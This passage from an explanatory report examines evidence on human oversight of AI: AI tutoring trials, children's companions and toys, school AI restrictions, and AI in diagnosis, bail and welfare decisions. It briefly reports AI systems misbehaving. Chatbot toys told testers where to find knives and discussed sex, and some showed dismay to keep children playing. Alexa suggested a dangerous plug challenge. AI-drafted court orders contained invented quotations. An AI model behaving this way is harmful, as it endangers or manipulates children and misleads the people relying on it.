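Defenders of human review can accept much of this evidence and still want a person involved. Someone affected by a decision may need a person who can listen to an objection or learn a fact that never reached the system, and experiments on average accuracy don't measure that. Removing the reviewer wouldn't fix a flawed algorithm, since the agency might use it unsupervised. Green's argument is stronger against a policy that counts the reviewer's presence as proof of safety than against review that someone has tested and found to work.

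There is also good evidence that people can improve on a machine. One team, whose results Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, used the same design and interface for several tasks and AI systems that were equally accurate. The last column below is a calculation of how often the person or the AI, or both, would be right if their errors were independent.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right |
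|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

On both tasks, a person who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI system could have done much better than the system alone. People came close to that level on the bird task, but on the hotel review task they would have done better to accept every suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the medical results from the Oxford study, where participants knew little medicine and could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

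If the hypothesis is right, accuracy will become a weaker reason for human review as models overtake people at more tasks. Review should stay useful longest on tasks that people find easy and models get wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people did best on pictures and models did worst, so a person who glances at a photograph might well catch a miscount that a second model would repeat.

Dividing the work may be better than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of a person and an AI system compared more favorably with people alone, and with whichever of the two did better alone, when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis suggested the same but included only three such experiments, too few to be conclusive. The 2026 finding is a correlation across studies, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways that explain the result.

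The evidence on explanations is more mixed. The 2024 analysis found that explaining the system's output made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report a similar gain over the better of the person or the AI alone, so an explanation may help people do the task without helping them notice when the system is wrong.

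## Should AI systems teach children or keep them company?

AI tutors have helped teenagers learn mathematics when a teacher planned the lesson or a human tutor checked each message. In a two-year trial that let children choose whether to use their AI tutor, most hardly used it. In another experiment, students who could get answers from a chatbot did worse in the exam that followed. Researchers know much less about younger children and have very little evidence that AI companions benefit children.

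These uses differ mainly in who is in charge. A teacher who directs an AI tutor chooses the task and sees how the child does. A child working alone decides when to ask for help, and whether to ask for an explanation or just the answer. With a companion, the conversation is the whole purpose, so no finished task brings it to an end.

### What a teacher does besides explaining

Suppose a girl adds a half and a third and gets two fifths. A good model can explain her mistake. A teacher also has to notice when she is nodding without understanding, and judge whether she would find the mistake herself if left alone for a minute. The teacher may drop the question if she is close to tears, but insist that she finish it if she is only bored. These judgements take social reasoning, and much of the evidence for them, such as her facial expression, is missing from a text chat.

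*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a Google model trained for teaching. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong on Eedi's online maths platform received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to the model. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced every message the model drafted before the student saw it.

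| | Written hint | Human tutor | AI tutor, checked by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any of the follow-up questions right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students answered that question without help. The checked AI tutor led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the uncertainty range is −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% chance that the AI tutor was better.

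The tutors changed 926 of the model's 3,617 messages. Only five contained a factual error, and none was harmful. The most common reason, in 44.3% of the edits (about one in nine of all the messages), was to adjust the pace before the student became exasperated. One tutor described the model probing an answer further when the child had understood it and wanted to leave. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone or added a personal touch. Some of those edits would be easy to avoid. For example, the model couldn't greet a returning student because nobody had given it a record of earlier sessions.

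So the human check mattered much more for timing than for mathematics, at least by this count. The five errors come from a review of the messages that tutors had changed, so the count would leave out any error that a tutor overlooked and approved. The trial also can't show how the model would have done without human checks. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) add in *One Click Away* that the platform presented the tutor to students as human, and teenagers might respond differently to a tutor they know is a machine.

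### When a teacher plans the lesson

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a larger trial of an AI tutor in ordinary lessons, with 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training.

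An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a margin of error from 0.027 to 0.488. That gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The researchers equate this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. Their conversion implies that students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a year, so even a moderate effect equals more than a year of progress.

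Stronger students gained more, with the benefit rising by 0.195 for each standard deviation in starting level. If the relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started the same distance below gained only about 0.06. The researchers acknowledge that educational technology often widens gaps this way, and suspect that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers hold some students back.

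The other classes kept their standard lessons, so the trial measures the combined effect of the devices, the work in pairs, the new lesson structure and Gemini. It doesn't show how much the AI contributed. The researchers say the teachers' work was as essential as the software. They work for or with the company that makes the product, although they registered their analysis plan in advance.

AI tools that assist teachers and tutors have had mixed results. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which a language model suggested replies to human tutors in real time. Students' mastery of topics rose by four percentage points, with the largest gains among students of the least experienced tutors. But Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in a Stanford review from November 2026, describe a study in Türkiye in which secondary teachers were given a general AI assistant. The teachers mostly used it to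 generate materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their students became less motivated, and the students of the weaker teachers learned less. These teachers had handed the AI part of the job that teachers kept in the Sierra Leone lessons.

### When the child decides

Oreopoulos and Low tested an AI tutor that students could choose whether to use, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in maths already attended daily small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which often included maths software without a chatbot.

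The programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the estimated effect of taking part for a full year was 0.14. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 on average. The gains were close to what other studies predict for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI, so the AI tutor may have added little or nothing.

The students' messages suggest why. Nearly all of them (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on a suggested prompt. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A tutor like this can help only if students recognise their confusion and are willing to admit it, whereas a teacher walking round the room can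 see who is stuck.

Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, takes a more favourable view in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, where he focuses on the figure of 0.14. This is a reasonable estimate for students who stayed in the sessions all year, but it covers the exercises and the chatbot together. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. Like Khanmigo, another AI tutoring programme had low use. LA School Report says its students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when the plan was for two half-hour sessions.

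Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start by itself during practice. That may help, but Walker and colleagues cite a study of American college students in which offering help to those who seemed to be struggling worked no better than waiting for them to ask.

Students may use chatbots to avoid doing the work. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Türkiye. One group practised maths with ordinary access to GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers, and a third with only their books and notes. Compared with the third group, practice scores were 48% higher with ordinary GPT-4 and 127% higher with the hints. On a later exam without AI, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than the third group, while those who had received hints scored about the same as the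 third group.

The hints prevented the harm, but the large gain in practice scores led to no detectable gain in exam scores. Scores that students earn with a chatbot's help are therefore poor evidence of what they have learned. The exams came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over a school year.

Walker and colleagues report a similar pattern outside a controlled experiment, on an American maths platform used in schools and colleges. After ChatGPT appeared, students began spending less time on written practice problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they also did worse on written problems relative to those with graphs.

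Withholding answers isn't always best. In another study in the Stanford review, 199 American college students learned more when a chatbot immediately gave them the answer with an explanation than when it started with encouragement and hints. Adults who volunteer for a study may read an explanation that a bored 14-year-old would skip. But adults can also do worse with AI tutors. In a study of AI tutors built into university courses, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) compared sections of the same course and found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

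The evidence is thin for a technology that so many children already use. By June 2026, the Stanford team had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education, and 52 met its standard for strong causal evidence. Of those, 42 studied tools for students, and most of the newer ones took place in colleges. The team's March review included no study of students' own use of AI in American schools, and the November update added five. A few studies tested students again after several days or a week, but none shows whether any gain lasts.

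### Companions and toys

An AI tutor does little damage if a child ignores it. An AI companion could do more because it works by holding the child's attention, and children have less experience than adults to help them judge it.

In November 2026, 404 Media reported on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The study found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have had such a friendship.

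The link with loneliness doesn't show that companions make people lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to look for company from a chatbot. Something else, such as a long illness or a move to a new city, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Surveying people only once can't separate these explanations, and this survey provides no evidence about children under 15.

An experiment can separate them by randomly assigning who gets a companion. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues did this, and its agreeable chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one. Walker and colleagues describe two studies of university students with more positive results. In one, 134 students either talked through social dilemmas with an AI companion every day for two weeks or kept a journal, and the companions improved their confidence in social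 situations. In the other, a well-being app strengthened students' resilience and sense of connection over six weeks but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. A parent can't infer much from either result about a seven-year-old, who is still learning how friendships work.

Nomisha Kurian argues in *'No, Alexa, no!'* (2024) that the risk to children comes from an "empathy gap". Children are more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as a lifelike confidant, but the system doesn't understand their needs and may respond badly when they confide in it. In one of Kurian's examples, from 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa answered a ten-year-old's request for a challenge by suggesting that she touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. Alexa had found the challenge on the web and was then a much simpler system than today's models, so the case is weak evidence of how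 often they make such errors. But it shows that a suggestion an adult might take as a bad joke can endanger a child, who may simply obey.

Toys bring such systems to children too young to type. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several toys with built-in chatbots. A teddy bear called Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches and, in long conversations, talked about sex in explicit detail. Its maker suspended sales. Some toys also expressed dismay when a tester wanted to stop playing, whereas a babysitter would normally set limits on play. Adults conducted the tests on only a few products, so the results show that these problems can occur but not how often.

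In 2025 OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18, while Anthropic required users of its Claude chatbot to be at least 18. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. These limits only work if the company knows how old a user is, and a child can easily enter a false date of birth. An age limit also covers tutoring and companionship alike, so a minimum age of 13 can stop a 12-year-old from getting help with maths while letting a 14-year-old spend the night talking to the same chatbot as a friend.

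### What New York and Los Angeles restricted

The two largest school districts in the United States both restricted students' use of generative AI on 2 September 2026. Neither policy bans AI from schools altogether, and they differ a good deal.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students affected | Nearly 600,000, from age-two classes to 8th grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What is restricted | Any software with generative AI that students use themselves | Generative AI tools on the district's laptops and tablets |
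| High schools | Limited use | Same block as the other grades |
| Duration | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Next step | Recommendations in April 2027 | Recommendations by the end of the school year |

In *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the NYC Mayor's Office announced a ban on companion chatbots in every grade. High school students take two 45-minute lessons about AI, and up to 50,000 of them can join one of five supervised pilots, most of which allow well under an hour of use a week. The New York City Public Schools policy exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities and keeps other necessary tools available to them and to students learning English. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not use it for grading, monitoring behaviour or decisions such as who moves up a grade.

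Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, reports that New York will switch off the generative AI in roughly 38 other products, or drop any product where it can't do so. The products include Amira, which listens to children read and gives them feedback.

Los Angeles previously let students aged 13 and over use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. The new block surprised even members of the school board. Dale notes in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that students can still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices, unless they are signed in to their district account.

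### The case for waiting, and the case against

In the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), from the NYC Mayor's Office, Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued from the lack of evidence, saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. His claim is nearly right. The Sierra Leone trial covered grades 7 and 8, but Google ran it. The Tennessee trial, published the month before, was independently funded and found gains in middle schools, though they probably came from the practice exercises rather than the chatbot.

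Mamdani also compared AI to a kitchen stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told Education Week (2026) that AI risks undermining children's independent thinking, their ability to take feedback and their trust in their teachers. She also sees benefits when schools use AI very narrowly and combine it with vetted content. For the youngest children, then, a year's delay gives up a benefit that nobody has shown convincingly, and it leaves more of the school day for reading aloud, arguing and playing with others.

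The main objection concerns children whose families can't pay for help. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that children of middle- and upper-income parents will learn to use AI anyway, and that poor children will suffer. An opinion article in City Journal argues that AI could give students individual support that exhausted teachers with large classes can't. Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about $15 per student a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

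The results for struggling students weaken that argument. They gained least in Sierra Leone, and in Tennessee, where every student in the trial's sessions was behind, most didn't use the tutor. For these children, a chatbot is a poor substitute for a human tutor. But the cheap software did raise their scores somewhat, and a district that withdraws a product because it can't turn off the chatbot may also lose useful exercises.

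The Los Angeles policy is harder to defend for teenagers. It removes the supervised uses, which have the best supporting evidence, while students can still paste their homework into an ordinary chatbot on their phones. That is close to the unrestricted access that lowered exam scores in Türkiye. New York's exceptions for high schools avoid part of this problem. In Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (2026), a researcher who has studied education for 25 years argues that the city is still too strict with older students, who need experience with a technology that will shape their work and politics. The researcher has few objections to the limits for young children, and admits that none of these positions has much scientific evidence behind it.

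Enforcement will be difficult in both cities because, as Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, companies are quickly building generative AI into all kinds of digital tools. Some parents think New York didn't go far enough. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group there, objects that the pilots will make high school students "guinea pigs for big tech" before safeguards exist.

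New York has promised to treat the year as a trial and publish what it learns, but the trial's design will make it hard to learn much. The restriction covers every class up to 8th grade, so the city has no similar classes with AI to compare them with. High schools apply to join the pilots, and those that apply probably have more enthusiastic teachers than those that don't. If more schools apply than the city can take, it could choose by lottery, which would allow a fair comparison between the schools that were chosen and those that weren't.

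## Which high-stakes decisions should a person make?

A person should make decisions that weigh one person's interests against another's, such as how severely to punish someone, and decisions where the law requires an official to consider individual circumstances. The case for leaving predictions and diagnoses to people is weaker. Simple formulas have matched or beaten experts at many predictions since the 1950s, and AI systems now outscore doctors on written medical cases.

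People who want to keep a decision away from machines usually give one of four reasons. Better models weaken only one of them directly.

| Reason to keep a person | Effect of better models | What might satisfy it without a person deciding every case |
|---|---|---|
| The machine errs too often or too unpredictably | Weakens it | Tests on real cases, with doubtful ones passed to a person |
| Someone must answer for the result | Little change | An agency or company that accepts liability |
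| The person affected has a claim to human consideration | Little change | A hearing before someone who can change the result |
| People need to keep the skill | Often strengthens it | Regular practice without the machine |

Answering for a decision means explaining it, accepting criticism or punishment for it, and putting right any mistakes. A model can write an explanation, but it can't be punished, for example by losing a professional licence. An organisation can still answer for a decision that none of its staff made. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

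The claim to human consideration is harder to define. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offered one version in 2019, arguing that in a democracy, whoever judges others should be open to judgement in turn, which a machine can't be, however accurate it becomes. One weakness of this argument is that a judge who orders evictions is unlikely to be evicted.

A skill may be worth keeping even after a machine becomes better at it than people. The US Navy dropped training in navigation by the stars in the 2000s, then brought it back about a decade later, partly because an enemy can jam satellite signals. The more reliable a machine is, the less people practise. But some skills aren't worth preserving, and the argument for keeping a skill applies only where someone has to check the machine or take over when it fails.

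### Calculating and judging

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw the program as a step towards automated therapy.

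Weizenbaum distinguished calculating, which applies rules to given facts, from judging, which can compare things that have no common unit. He thought judgement drew on the experience of living a human life. A benefits officer calculates when counting how many months a claimant has lived in the country, and judges when deciding whether a sick child excuses a missed appointment.

John McCarthy, who proposed in 1959 to give machines common sense, once asked Weizenbaum what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum disagreed, partly because he thought a computer could never fully acquire the knowledge people gain from having bodies and growing up among other people. That claim looks weaker now that models can predict Americans' everyday norms better than almost any individual American.

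His moral objection was that it is wrong to replace a person with a computer in work that requires respect, understanding and love, whatever the computer knows. Test scores can't refute this objection, but it gives little guidance about which decisions are of that kind. It probably applies to sentencing someone to prison but not to issuing a parking fine.

### Formulas against experts

The main evidence against relying on expert judgement began with a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl. It covered about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as who would succeed in training or reoffend after prison. In nearly all the studies, the rules did as well as the clinicians or better.

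One of the best-known later examples is a rule that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1965. It used five scores from a standard personality questionnaire to separate patients with psychosis from those with neurosis, the two broad diagnoses of the time:

score = L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

Each abbreviation stands for one scale of the questionnaire. The rule classified a score of 45 or more as psychosis and a lower score as neurosis. It was right for 70% of 861 patients. The 29 clinicians who saw the same questionnaire results averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

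In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared statistical methods with expert judgment. The statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they clearly outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts clearly did better in 6% to 16%. This is partly because a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas an expert may weigh them differently from one occasion to the next.

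Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but someone knows that he has just broken his leg. The broken leg is an unstated constraint, much like the need to have the car at the car wash. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that experts who are allowed to override a formula tend to see too many cases as exceptions.

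The formulas' record may not hold for language models. Researchers had tested each formula against known outcomes for one narrow question, and anyone could see how it worked. A language model can answer almost any question, including many on which nobody has tested it.

The studies also concern predictions, and a prediction doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a judge must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. Let p be the probability that the defendant commits an offence if released, h the harm the offence would do, and c the harm of detention. If the judge counts only these harms, detention is justified when:

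p × h > c, or p > c / h

A formula can estimate the probability that a defendant will commit an offence if released. If detention does a tenth as much harm as the offence, the threshold for detention is 10%, and a judge would detain a defendant whose risk is 30%. If detention does half as much harm, the threshold is 50%, and the judge would release the same defendant. Data can inform the comparison of harms, but somebody has to decide how to weigh a stranger's safety against a month of the defendant's liberty.

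Meehl's evidence undermines Weizenbaum's position less than it first seems to, because much of what clinicians regarded as judgement was prediction, which calculation did better.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concluded in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people should not have a general right to have a human, rather than a machine, decide their case. Huq reached this conclusion after examining several possible justifications for such a right.

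Accuracy can't support a general right to a human decision, because machines are sometimes more accurate than officials. A right to take part and hear reasons doesn't clearly require a human either, since many officials decide without meeting the person concerned, and nobody can inspect the workings of an official's mind. Officials also treat people as members of a group, for example when they expect a defendant with three earlier convictions to reoffend, so that objection to machines applies to them too. Huq finds that harms to the wider public don't justify a general right either.

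Instead, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system whose designers have properly addressed due process, privacy and discrimination. He thinks limits on machine decisions should depend on what predictive tools can technically do.

The argument is persuasive against a right that covers every decision, down to parking fines, but less so for the most serious decisions. Officials often fail to listen, but that is a reason to make them listen, and a person facing prison may reasonably want more than an accurate result. The technical limits Huq described have also changed since 2020. Language models can now respond to an objection with reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the model's answer.

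### Diagnosing patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, one simulated doctor tracks the possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third monitors the cost of tests.

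The hardest 304 cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them to teach doctors. Each starts with a short description of the patient. The doctor or AI system being tested then questions a "Gatekeeper", a language model that has the full case file and reveals only the information requested. If the doctor or system orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

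According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the benchmark's complex cases. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The emergency result matters more for everyday care, since few patients have the kind of illness that journals publish as a diagnostic puzzle.

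The simulated panel did more to lower costs than to raise accuracy. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with an ordinary prompt and 81.9% with MAI-DxO, while the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. The model on its own identified an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, questions about hand sanitiser came first, and the diagnosis was correct at a cost of $795.

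Part of the gap reflects the choice of doctors. The 21 doctors in the 2025 version were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They also worked alone and without references. EconoTimes notes that the *Science* study did not compare the system with specialist teams either. The choice of doctors is a less convincing explanation for the emergency cases, which generalists see more often.

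Simulated cases also leave out much of what a doctor deals with. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* acknowledges that its journal cases included no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints, so the study could not measure false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 people with headaches have something dangerous, a system that detects 9 of them but also flags 5% of the others will send about 59 people for urgent tests, about 50 of whom have nothing dangerous. The same system would show 90% accuracy and no false alarms if it were tested only on the 10 sick people.

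Patients also give less complete information than a case file. In the British study by Bean and colleagues, people often left out symptoms. In an interview for *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026), Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older multiple-choice tests: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The Gatekeeper makes the task more realistic by withholding information until someone asks for it, but it still answers from a file that doctors wrote. The simulation also counts the price of tests but not pain, risk or waiting, and it stops at the diagnosis, before treatment.

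In another 2026 *Science* study, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors the written records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. Using only what staff knew when the patient arrived, o1 gave the right or nearly right diagnosis 67% of the time, and the doctors 55% and 50%. A summary for clinicians, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), recommends using such models to supplement a doctor's own reasoning until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

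Microsoft plans a test of that kind at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Lapid reports that patients in emergency waiting rooms will talk to MAI-DxO, which will judge how urgently they need care. Researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently.

If that test goes well, error rates will be a poor reason to insist that a doctor make every diagnosis. The other reasons would still apply to choosing a treatment, which the diagnosis seldom settles. An 80-year-old with a slow-growing cancer may prefer to leave it untreated, depending on what she wants from her remaining years. She should make that choice, and a doctor can help her think it through and take responsibility for the care that follows.

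### Judging defendants and lawsuits

Bail decisions depend heavily on prediction, and the evidence on them resembles Meehl's. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of New York City arrests. They estimated that if judges had followed it, the city could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no more crime. The study counts missed court dates as crime.

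These are estimates, since nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But a later American study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so a few judges seem to notice relevant facts that the algorithm misses.

Deciding a lawsuit involves more than prediction. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's ruling conflict with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges were mostly swayed by sympathy and not by precedent.

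People who think judges should apply the law as written will prefer GPT-4o's answers, while those who think judges should soften it in hard cases will prefer the human judges' answers. Greater accuracy can't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about which answers are accurate.

A case from July 2025 shows how AI can enter a judgment without anyone deciding that it should. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named plaintiffs who were not part of the case and quoted words that the law did not contain. He replaced the order after the state's lawyers asked about the errors. In a letter made public that October, Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that his office had issued the draft before completing its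 usual checks. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, also withdrew a faulty ruling in July, and later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research.

Better models will make such errors rarer, and software can already check whether a quotation exists. But Wingate's order would have been troubling even without a mistake in it. The parties were entitled to assume that the judge had considered their arguments, and by signing the order he indicated that he had. Judges have long signed drafts written by clerks, so the use of a machine is only part of the problem. A judge who reads a draft closely and is willing to reject it has made the decision, whether a clerk or a model wrote the draft.

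The case also shows what it means to answer for a decision, since Wingate had to correct the order and explain himself in public. He did so only because opposing lawyers had a strong reason to read every line, and many people who deal with the state have no lawyer.

### Cutting off benefits

In Australia, software cancelled jobseekers' welfare payments when they repeatedly failed to meet requirements such as attending appointments. A 2022 change in the law required officials to consider a person's circumstances before deciding whether to cancel, but nobody updated the software. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the software had cancelled the payments of 964 people without this review between April 2022 and July 2024.

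The software used ordinary rules, not a language model, and it seems to have applied them as designed. A more accurate version would have cancelled the same payments. The failure was that nobody asked whether the claimant had been ill or had lost a home. Weizenbaum wanted to leave that kind of judgement to people.

A language model could now ask those questions, and might be more patient than an overworked official. It could be useful for gathering a claimant's explanation and perhaps for granting clearly valid claims. Cutting off someone's income is different because the harm is immediate, the claimant may struggle to appeal, and the law required discretion as well as a correct reading of the file.

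The argument from errors is also stronger in welfare than in diagnosis, because people's lives are hard to predict. In a contest whose results were published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades from thousands of facts about each of several thousand American families. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables, and a more powerful model can't recover information that is missing from the data.

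Amsterdam built a system to flag welfare applications for investigation and tried hard to make it fair, according to a June 2025 report by *MIT Technology Review* and others. In a live trial, the system did no better than caseworkers and showed new biases, so the city abandoned it.

### What the public would keep for people

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans which jobs they would let AI take over. In the abstract of *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), they distinguish objections to AI's performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections of principle, which do not.

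*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a survey by Friis and Riley of 2,357 participants, covering 940 occupations. Participants accepted automation for about 30% of the occupations with today's AI, and for 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a person. Between 94% and 96% supported AI as an aid to human workers. Participants objected on principle to automating about 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership.

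The Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) attributes resistance to AI taking over jobs to doubts about whether it can do the work, not to ethical objections. That explanation doesn't fit 12% of the occupations. The ranking of any single job is uncertain because each received only about 25 ratings. The survey also asked about whole occupations rather than individual tasks, and a doctor's job includes both reading scans and telling parents that their child is dying.

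Other research suggests that opposition to AI is harder to change. In a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), most American opponents of AI said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. The two findings are compatible because this one covers only people who already oppose AI. People may also misjudge how they would react to a technology they haven't yet used.

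*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025) examined 100 uses of AI and found that five perceived qualities predicted people's acceptance very accurately: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Better models could make AI seem less risky and more beneficial, but they wouldn't necessarily change whether anyone seems accountable.

People also judge a machine that divides money differently from one that enforces a fair division. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US to judge moves in two economic games. In one, a player divides £10 with a stranger who has no say. Participants rated 11 splits and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own taste. They judged offers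 less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf. But in the other game, where the second player can refuse, they thought it no worse for a machine to reject an offer than for a person to reject one.

In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, but 70% accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. Most respondents probably pictured a dishonest stranger when they answered the fraud question, and they might answer differently if they imagined the software flagging their own claim.

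## What do laws require of human oversight?

The main rule already in force, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), generally forbids companies and authorities from making important decisions about people by machine alone. The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring that a competent person be able to override and stop a high-risk system, but legislators have postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest. None of the laws in the table sets a minimum share of errors that the human overseer must catch.

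| Law | When it applies | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Significant decisions generally can't be fully automated |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Someone must be able to oversee the system while it runs |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | People can ask for a review after an unfavourable decision |
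| California, privacy regulations | From 1 January 2027 | Extra duties apply if no qualified person reviews the output |

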